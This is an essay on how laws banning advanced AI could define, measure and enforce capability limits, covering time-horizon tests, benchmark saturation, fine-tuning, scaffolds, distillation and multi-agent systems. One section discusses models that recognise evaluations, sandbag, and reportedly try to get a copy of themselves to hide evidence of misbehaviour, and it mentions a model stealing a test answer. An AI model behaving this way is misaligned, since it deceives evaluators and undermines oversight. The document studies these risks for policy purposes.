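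If a statute had banned systems with a horizon above 24 hours, METR's standard method would have put Sol under the limit and the other two would have put it over. A legislature could choose the scoring rule in advance, but the right choice depends on the harm it wants to prevent. Stealing the answer should not earn Sol credit on a test of whether it can write software, but it should probably count as evidence that Sol can break into computers.

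Even with the scoring rule settled, the interval of 5 to 40 hours includes the 24-hour limit, so a prosecutor could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Sol was above the limit, and OpenAI could not prove that it was below. The outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. A court applying a criminal law would acquit OpenAI, while a licensing law that required the developer to prove safety would keep Sol off the market on the same evidence.

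METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to advise the public, but in court either side could object that a trend across other companies' models is weak evidence about Sol.

METR's measurements also change when it improves its tests. In January 2026, it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed others (METR 2026). GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. A three-hour limit would have permitted GPT-5 before the revision and banned it afterwards. METR points out that the new estimates generally fell within its earlier confidence intervals, but the interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which is too wide for most legal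 limits. More data on human performance would help. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

### Whether the tasks resemble the danger

Even a precise measurement would be of little use to a court if the tasks had little to do with the harm. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's software tasks are contrived and that its comparison with humans relies on a very small, biased sample. METR concedes the first point. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that change.

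Data from inside AI companies suggests that this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Even the lowest of METR's three figures for Sol would predict success on more than half the tasks in both groups. METR and OpenAI used different tasks, so their results need not agree. Still, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses evidence of this kind to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

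If Naam is right, a ban on systems that automate AI research would cover too many systems if it relied on METR's time horizon. The same objection is weaker for hacking. A break-in has a clear outcome that a program can often check, so a self-contained test is fairly close to real hacking. A legislature should therefore choose a test for each harm instead of one general score.

METR has begun to add messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are a more valid test of whether AI can replace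 researchers, but their results are harder to reproduce because another group of researchers might have found some of the designs useful.

The British draft defines superintelligence by the power to defeat the army or the police. There is no valid test for that power, so evaluators could test only component skills such as hacking and persuasion.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests work only if the system tries to do well. Cohen and colleagues warned that a model that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. Such a model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

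Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied with OpenAI whether models behave better when they recognise a test, and published the results in September 2025. In one experimental training run, awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. When the researchers varied this awareness, more aware models took fewer covert actions, such as breaking rules and hiding it. The study detected awareness from the reasoning that models write before they answer, so it would have missed a model that recognised a test without writing that down. These results mean that evaluators cannot assume a model will treat a test like ordinary work. The rise does not show that models commonly hide what they can do, because it comes from a single run and concerns behaviour rather than skill.

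METR's report on Sol describes substantial situational awareness, meaning that the model reasoned about its evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed such behaviour. It said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. That is reasonable for a researcher, but a legal test could not work that way, because a developer would have no way to show compliance if even good results raised suspicion.

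A ban would make capability tests less reliable by giving developers a reason to cheat. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and a company could train a model to do badly on anything that looked like an official evaluation. Inspectors could check for this by training a copy of the model to succeed at the test tasks, since a hidden skill usually returns with much less training than a new one takes. They would need access to the model's weights or a company willing to run the training for them.

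### Scores that go out of date

Epoch AI's FrontierMath shows how quickly a legal limit based on a benchmark score could become obsolete. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Epoch had also published a corrected version in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 of the original 50 in the hardest tier. A company prosecuted under the first version could have correctly argued that the test was faulty.

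If a legislature in July 2025 had banned any system scoring above 50% on that tier, when the best result was 5%, the ban would have covered a model that OpenAI was selling by September 2026. That would be justified if 50% marked the point at which a system became dangerous. But legislators might choose such a number mainly because it seems far off, and it would then be hard to defend once ordinary products passed it.

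Saturation also makes it impossible to set a limit above the test's range. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used for Sol. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs a mix of tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with an estimate of 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours. A ban on systems with a one-month horizon would need much harder tasks, and someone would have to pay people to spend a month on each.

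Clause 13(3) of ControlAI's draft deals with this by keeping scores out of the statute. The Home Secretary may prescribe evaluation methods and thresholds in regulations, which normally take effect unless Parliament objects, so the government can replace a saturated test quickly. A result above a threshold is evidence of a material improvement in a precursor skill, but "not conclusive evidence", so a developer can challenge a faulty test. Developers have less certainty under this approach, because they could still face prosecution for results below every threshold if experts considered the improvement meaningful.

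### How companies already decide

OpenAI and Anthropic have made decisions of this kind about their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the whole GPT-5.6 family as High in the first two areas and below High in self-improvement.

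In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level. The 2025 version of the framework describes this level roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The designation determined the model's safeguards, not whether it could exist. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the designation and limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

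Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, had reached the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with known kinds of weapon, but not its second, which concerns novel ones. This shows that an evaluator can distinguish between related capabilities.

In both cases, the company that built the model made the decision, mostly on its own evidence. A company can also act on a doubt. OpenAI was right to treat "we cannot rule it out" as a reason for extra security, but a prosecutor has to prove a defendant's guilt, not just show that it can't be ruled out.

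Outsiders can disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a capability threshold, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* defines that threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic stated in August 2026 that its models had not reached it, and invited METR to investigate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that the rate of improvement was about twice the earlier one, the figure Reason cited, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the findings that the threshold had "already been crossed", as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

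A regulator could act on that evidence but a criminal court probably could not, because the range from 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below the threshold. The threshold also describes how fast a company works, whereas a ban has to identify a system. If several models and a thousand employees produced the acceleration, a court could not easily say which model was illegal.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. OpenAI likewise had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust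 formal oversight. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies grant such access at their discretion, and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence required of bank examiners. A capability test with legal force would need evaluators who do not require a company's permission to examine its models or publish their findings.

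### Testing a system before it exists

Evaluators can test a system only after someone has built it, which is too late for a ban on development. Testing at release would be even later, and would have missed three internal models in Anthropic's data that were better than any the public had seen. A ban on development therefore has to rely on forecasts, tests during training, or proxies.

Forecasts are the weakest basis for punishment. If the time horizon doubles every d days, it grows over a year by a factor of

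2^(365/d).

METR's January revision gives a doubling time for the horizon of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year at the first rate and seventeenfold at the second. If a developer's best model had a two-hour horizon, the developer and a regulator could honestly disagree about its successor a year later, with the developer predicting 14 hours and the regulator 34.

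Forecasters have also been wrong by much more. One research team used data up to April 2026 to predict that models answering without written reasoning could exceed a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra nearly saturated that test too, but even the low end of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast.

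Tests during training give better evidence. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training. A regulator could require them to test each checkpoint, or every tenth one, and to stop if the score came near a limit. METR says a full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, so a three-month training run would have time for only a few unless the developer paused it. An early checkpoint can also do badly because it hasn't had the later training that turns a text predictor into a competent agent. The limit would need a safety margin. For example, if developers had to stop at a quarter of the banned time horizon, the time horizon could double twice before reaching the banned level.

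A checkpoint test cannot prevent every dangerous model, because a checkpoint that exceeds the limit already exists by the time it is tested. ControlAI's draft addresses this by including "partially trained models" among the items a developer forfeits on conviction.

The remaining option is a proxy such as training compute, which Heim and Koessler recommended as a filter. A law could use compute to determine which developers must submit to tests, and use the test results to determine whether training may continue. A large developer would then know before training began that its checkpoints had to pass.

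ControlAI's draft also uses test results as warnings. Under clause 8(4), a court deciding whether a developer was reckless must consider any failure to act on test results. This is fairer than punishing a developer for a capability nobody predicted, because the developer commits the offence by carrying on after seeing the evidence. Before any trial, clause 26 allows the Home Secretary to suspend an activity if a breach is likely and continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence.

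### Secret tests and fair notice

Developers who know a test's questions in advance can train a model on them or teach it to fail them. Clause 25 of the draft therefore allows inspectors to test a system in secret. An inspector may require access to the system and its tools, and may operate it without the company watching or recording, except as far as technical help requires. The inspector may also forbid the company to keep or disclose the test's content or detailed results. The government may publish only general conclusions, and must ensure that nobody can work out the test methods from them.

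Keeping the test tasks secret is compatible with fair notice, because that principle applies to the rule, not to every means of detecting a breach. Drivers need to know the speed limit but have no right to know where the police will put the radar. Similarly, a regulator could publish the capability it is testing for, the kinds of task, the scoring rule, the elicitation it will use and the limit, while keeping the particular tasks secret. Developers could then build similar tests and estimate their results beforehand. Clause 25 doesn't require the government to publish any of this. Regulations under clause 13 might, but under that clause they "may" prescribe evaluation methods and don't have to.

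Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a fair trial. Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems with care, yet errors in them went uncorrected for months, and a secret test gets less outside scrutiny. A defendant would want to know whether the tasks had mistakes, whether the inspector had counted cheating as success, and how many attempts the system had. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights normally gives defendants a chance to challenge the evidence against them. Clause 37 lets officials use information from inspections in prosecutions, but clause 25(7) lets the Home Secretary disclose only general conclusions from a test. If a judge applied that limit in court, the prosecution could present the inspector's conclusion but not explain how the inspector reached it.

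Parliament could fix this by letting a judge and a security-cleared defence expert see the whole test. The government would have to retire tasks that too many people had seen, which costs money but is routine for examination boards. Until such a procedure exists, a secret result should be enough to suspend a training run for a few months but not to send an engineer to prison, because the government can reverse a suspension if the test turns out to be wrong.

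## Changes after training: fine-tuning, scaffolding and distillation

A capability test covers only the version of a system that was tested. The developer, a customer or anyone who has downloaded the weights can later change the system, and the change may add abilities that the evaluators never saw. A ban therefore needs to specify when a change makes a lawful model unlawful, and who commits the offence.

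### Four ways to change a finished model

- Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It can teach a model to use a web browser, or remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. At six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. If the original training used 2.4 trillion tokens, that adds one part in 2,400.
- Scaffolding leaves the weights alone, so an inspector who compared them before and after would find no difference.
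- Longer reasoning at use means letting the model write out more intermediate steps, or try a problem many times and submit the best answer. If a model solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer, 100 attempts raise its chance of success to about 99%.
- Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill without repeating the teacher's training.

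Companies use all four every day for harmless purposes. A startup might distil a large model into a small one that reads only medical records or legal contracts, as Engine's *AI Essentials* explains. A law that treated every such change as creating a new, suspect model would burden thousands of firms that pose no danger.

### How much ability they add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the gains on a common scale. Suppose a model trained with C operations gets a better test score after some change, and that without the change it would have needed C′ operations to score as well. The compute-equivalent gain is then

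C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the change improved performance on the test as much as using five times as much training would have. Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
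| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Learning from a teacher model | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues calculated these gains from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single estimate. A 20-fold gain on arithmetic from using a calculator does not mean the model has improved that much in general. The figures are also out of date. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so prompting them to do so does not produce that gain again.

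Scaffolds still make a large difference to how well current models perform. In July 2026, OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, on the benchmark's official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI put the average human tester's score at 48%.

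OpenAI had an interest in showing that the benchmark underrated its model, but the organisation that runs the benchmark soon found an even larger gap.

### One model, two legal statuses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

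| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
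| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

A statute banning any model that scored 80% or more would have allowed OpenAI's Astra in the Standard harness and banned it in the other, at all six levels of effort, even though the weights were identical.

With a threshold of 50%, Astra in the Standard harness would have been illegal at high effort and legal at medium, although users can change the effort setting with each request. A regulator also could not assume that more reasoning always helps, because Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

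The statute could name one harness. Developers would then know in advance how the government would test their models, but a developer could pass the test in that harness and then sell the model with a better one. Or the law could count the best score that anyone obtains in any harness. That comes closer to measuring what the model can do, but anyone could then make another company's product illegal without warning by publishing a better scaffold. For a criminal offence, it is fairer to fix the harnesses beforehand, require evaluators to include the developer's own best one, and let the regulator add new ones for the future only.

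A cap on spending when the model is run would not have solved the problem, because the higher-scoring runs also cost less. ARC Prize found that, on the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

This gap is probably larger than most, because ARC-AGI-3 rewards remembering what was learned over many moves, and the Standard harness makes that difficult. A test made of short, separate questions would depend much less on memory. The games also measure puzzle-solving, which is not a capability anyone proposes to ban. But breaking into a computer network also takes many steps, so a hacking test could be just as sensitive to the scaffold.

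Many news reports carelessly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did so. A prosecutor who presented those two numbers to a jury would badly exaggerate how much the model itself had improved.

### What existing rules count

The European Union's AI Act does not specify when a person who modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold.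 For a model with systemic risk, that third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more operations on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed number would treat similar changes differently. It admits that few modifications currently reach a third. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, since most firms that adapt a model take on no new duties. That is sensible when the duties are mainly documentation and risk management. The guidelines are not binding, and the underlying question is whether a change has significantly altered the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

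If the original developer changes a model, the Commission treats all the developer's later work, including distillation, as part of the same model and counts the compute for that work toward the 10²⁵ threshold. Responsibility therefore depends on who does the training. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the guidelines suggest that control of the weights may determine who that is.

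California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also counts compute from both the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to an existing model, whether by fine-tuning or other "material modifications". New York has adopted the same wording. The law firm Cooley points out that later training can push a model over the threshold even if the first run stayed below it.

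The wording is less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model. Suppose company X trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and company Y fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁴. The total is just over the 10²⁶ threshold, but the statute regulates a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute to train the model, and Y used only 2% of it. Y would argue that the definition does not cover it. The state could reply that Y used X's compute by building on X's model. This ambiguity is tolerable in a transparency law, but a statute under which Y's engineers could go to prison would have to resolve it.

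California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with outsiders more directly. Its term "covered model derivative" included copies of a regulated model with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A copy also remained a derivative after fine-tuning with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An earlier version of the bill defined a post-training modification as changing the model's capabilities "by any means", according to the California Assembly's analysis. This wording could cover a scaffold, which a count of training operations would miss.

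### A model that gains 5%

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under a legal limit of 10²⁵. Another company then gives it 5% more training, or 4.5 × 10²³ operations.

| Rule | What would trigger it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 10²⁵ on all training | A total above 10²⁵ | Lawful, at 9.45 × 10²⁴ |
| EU one-third rule | A modification above 3 × 10²⁴ | The modifier does not become a provider |
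| California and New York | A total above 10²⁶ | Not covered |
| MIRI treaty draft | Post-training above 10²³ | Banned |

The first three results would be the same whether the extra training taught the model harmless skills or dangerous ones. If the company used the 5% to train the model on a teacher model's explanations and achieved the tenfold gain that Davidson and colleagues estimated, the model would perform those tasks as well as one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nine times the limit.

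The MIRI draft does better because it sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. But fine-tuning on the scale of Toolformer, at 0.1% of the original compute, would take only 9 × 10²¹ operations here, which is below even the draft's reporting threshold. Adding a new scaffold would require no training.

A slightly larger modification exposes a gap in the European rule. If the outside company added 12%, the total would reach 1.008 × 10²⁵ and cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The original developer would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the same work. But 12% is much less than a third, so the outside company is not the provider under the indicative test, and apparently nobody has to notify. If three companies modified a model in turn, each adding 30% to what it received, the total would more than double without any of them reaching a third.

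A drafter could close both gaps by requiring anyone who modifies a model to add the compute they use to a running total and pass that total on with the weights. This would not catch gains that need little compute. A regulator can find those only by testing the model again after any change that a competent developer would expect to matter.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a different precaution, a safety buffer, under which protective measures begin below the level of capability that looks dangerous. If a legislature feared what an unmodified model trained with 10²⁵ operations could do, and expected later changes to improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, it would set the limit at 10²⁴. But nobody knows the right factor, which differs from task to task. The paper also leaves open how the gains change as models grow and how far the gains from several techniques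 add up.

### New York's rule on distillation

Distillation is hard to cover with a compute limit because most of the relevant training happened in another model. Suppose a company pre-trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then trains it on 10 billion tokens of a teacher model's answers. The first stage takes 4.8 × 10²³ operations and the second only 4.8 × 10²⁰. Together they come to less than half the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, although the teacher might have taken a hundred times that limit to train.

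New York tried to deal with this in the original RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The act covered any model produced by distilling a frontier model if the compute used to train the smaller model cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

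That last condition was the best part of the definition. Without it, the law might have covered the startup's model for reading medical records as soon as its training costs passed $5 million. But the definition would have missed several kinds of student. It would not have covered a student as large as its teacher, because it required the student to be smaller. It also would not have covered a student trained by reinforcement learning, with the teacher only marking its answers, because that is not supervised learning. The rule applied only to students of a model that itself exceeded the compute and cost thresholds, so it left out the student of a student. And the $5 million minimum would have excluded the cheapest copies, which a ban would most need to reach.

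None of this is now law, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed the rule on distillation, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) counts training operations the same way California does and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments also dropped a useful testing duty that covered all four routes. The original Act required large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could modify a model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

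Distillation has since become the subject of a trade dispute. eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* (2026) describes companies accusing rivals of copying "millions of answers at a time", and the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model reportedly far cheaper than its US competitors, renewed the dispute. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues that policymakers should regulate harmful conduct rather than the technique itself. That advice also suits a ban on dangerous systems, which need not depend on whether a student model's developer paid for the teacher model's answers or stole them.

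A ban could instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. This would stop developers from using distillation to get under the limit, but it would also ban a model that can only read contracts if its teacher was a frontier model. Courts would have difficulty deciding which teachers to count, because the web now contains so much chatbot text that almost any new language model has learned something from larger ones. It would be better to use distillation as a reason to test the student, and to ban the student only if it has a prohibited capability.

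### "Readily convertible" in firearms law

Sanders and Casar's US bill instead bans a system before anyone modifies it, if it "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned capabilities. In their summary, that wording appears only in the test of cognitive performance. The separate test of power over humanity covers what the system can already do, so a model that could be modified in one evening to overthrow a government might not be banned under either test.

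US firearms law has used a similar standard since 1968. The Gun Control Act's definition of a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile by means of an explosive. In 2022, the federal firearms agency, the ATF, issued a rule applying the Act to kits for assembling guns at home. Makers and owners sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a beginner had turned one kit into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The Court decided only that the Act covers some kits, and did not settle how much work a kit must require to fall outside it.

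Under the ATF's rule, officials judge whether an object can "readily" be converted by the time, ease, expertise, equipment, parts and expense involved, how much of the object has to change, and whether the process would ruin it. By almost all of these factors, an open-weight version of C, the chat model, is readily convertible into D, the general agent. The scaffold is free, installing it may take minutes, and the weights do not change. The Supreme Court accepted "readily" for gun kits, which suggests that "easily" need not be too vague to enforce.

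Still, ease of conversion is harder to judge for AI than for guns. Everyone agrees on what a working pistol does, so a court has to judge only how much effort it takes to make one from a kit. A jury in an AI case would have to decide how easily a person could turn C into a prohibited system when the definition of that system is itself in dispute. Converting a kit also yields only one gun, while the method for converting a model can be shared. The first person to turn a model into an agent may need months of expert work, but once she publishes her scaffold, a teenager can download it and repeat the conversion. A model could therefore become "easily" modifiable years after its release, even if its developer does nothing.

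*Garland v. Cargill* (2024) shows the danger of defining the finished product by its mechanism. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a rifle slide back and forth so that the trigger repeatedly strikes the shooter's finger, and the rifle fires almost as fast as an automatic weapon. The ATF classified bump stocks as machine guns after a gunman in Las Vegas killed dozens of people with rifles fitted with them. The Supreme Court rejected the classification 6–3 because the trigger still moved once for every shot and the shooter had to keep pushing the rifle forward by hand.

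A statute that banned models able to "call tools without human input" would invite the same defence. An operator could have an employee press a key before each step and argue that the agent never acted alone. Congress could have avoided the problem with bump stocks by setting a maximum rate of fire. An AI statute can likewise describe what the modified system achieves and say as little as possible about how its parts fit together.

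Congress also restricts weapons converted into machine guns and parts made solely for that conversion, but it chose not to ban every gun that someone could make automatic. Lawmakers could copy this for AI by leaving C lawful and punishing whoever builds or runs D. Banning the parts would be harder because few scaffolds exist solely to make an illegal agent. Thousands of innocent programs also use browser tools or notes files.

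### The effect on open models

Opponents can fairly object that an "easily modified" standard would ban every capable open model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and none of the original safeguards is sure to survive. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, limit fine-tuning and withdraw the service, but an open developer can do none of these things. If two companies released equally capable models, the standard would penalize only the one that published its weights.

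The objection is strongest against bills that set a low capability threshold for the banned class. If the law bans only systems able to overpower a state, and inexpensive modifications could not make today's open models that capable, all of them stay lawful. If it bans any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, it could cover many of them. But if an afternoon's work would turn an open model into the banned agent, permitting the model means permitting the agent, and the objection becomes an argument against the ban itself.

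A statute could narrow the standard by setting numerical limits. For example, it could treat a model as convertible only if a competent programmer with no special training in AI, using only public software and data, could give it the banned capability within 100 hours and for less than $10,000 in computing costs. These limits would also determine which modifications evaluators must try.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Fine-tuning at 0.01% of that, roughly the share in an early experiment with web browsing, would cost $5,000 and fall within a $10,000 limit. Toolformer's 0.1% would cost $50,000 and learning from a teacher at 2.5% would cost $1.25 million, so both would fall outside it. The limit therefore protects the public from hobbyists but not from a well-funded gang. Raising it to $2 million would protect against both, and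 would make far more open models illegal.

A developer could show compliance by hiring an independent team to attempt the conversion within those limits before release. If the team succeeds, the developer must not publish the weights. The team's failure is weaker evidence, since another team might have found a way, but it should be enough to protect an honest developer from a criminal charge.

The law also needs to specify the date as of which a model is judged. For an open model, criminal liability should depend on the tools that were public when the developer released the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Later scaffolds remain a risk, which is a reason to require a safety buffer before release. A regulator can retest a closed model whenever tools improve and order its developer to restrict it.

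The same distinction is decisive for F, the planner behind a proof checker. Anyone who holds F's weights can delete the checker and have something like D within minutes, so a published F would be among the easiest systems to convert. If the planner and checker run together on a secured server, and customers receive only actions that have passed the check, only a company insider or a successful thief could convert it.

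## Many permitted systems acting as one

Someone who cannot turn one lawful model into a banned agent may get the same result by connecting several lawful systems. Suppose a law bans any AI system that performs at expert level on more than half of a list of 1,000 tasks. Test system E consists of a coordinating program and 300 narrow agents, each of which has mastered three listed tasks that no other agent can do. Each agent covers 0.3% of the list, far below the limit, but if the coordinator sends every task to the right agent, E as a whole covers 90%.

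More generally, let Tᵢ be the set of listed tasks that agent i can do well enough. The whole can do at least the tasks in

T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ,

and usually more, because some tasks need several skills in succession. Whether E is legal depends on whether a court counts it as one system or as 301.

Existing texts rarely settle whether many AI systems acting together count as one. ControlAI's British draft does not specify where one AI system ends and another begins. Clause 35 requires the Home Secretary's annual report to consider the "aggregation or coalescence of capabilities", but the offences do not mention it. The EU's AI Act is no clearer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the legislature chose to regulate AI systems rather than architectures so that it would not have to update the definition whenever designs changed. E can therefore be an AI system however its parts fit together,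 and each part can be one too.

Counting the agents doesn't help either. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission for describing agentic AI as several agents under a coordinator. That description fits E but leaves out D, a single model in a scaffold, which may be just as capable. The paper argues that what a system can do to the world depends on its tools and whether it runs in a loop, and that the number of models matters little.

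### General ability from limited parts

The idea that general AI need not be a single agent comes largely from the engineer Eric Drexler. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task such as translating or designing engines. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could add those it lacked. Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of the space of all tasks. Many small tiles can cover a large area, so a law that limits the range of tasks each service can perform does not limit the range they can perform together.

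The coordinator need not be very intelligent. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services by vectors, long lists of numbers that place similar things close together. Software can then compare a task's vector q with each service's vector k by computing

similarity = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

and pick the service with the highest result. The online retailer Alibaba already matches customers to products in roughly this way. An inspector who searched E for a clever program in charge might find only a search index.

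Drexler mostly welcomes the prospect of such services, because engineers who optimise a service for one task tend to remove unrelated abilities, and people can use one service to criticise another's proposals. But he accepts that someone could combine services into a unitary general agent, that agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident, and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. In his later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he proposes that the concept of superintelligence should include compositions of AI systems.

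*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* later objected that he neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. His report had left the impression that companies would train a new model for each task. Today, the agent that reconciles E's invoices may be a general model given a short instruction to do so. If so, a ban on systems that someone could easily modify may already cover it, whether or not it is combined with other agents. The combination matters most when the agents really are narrow, or when they are general but each falls a little short of the limit.

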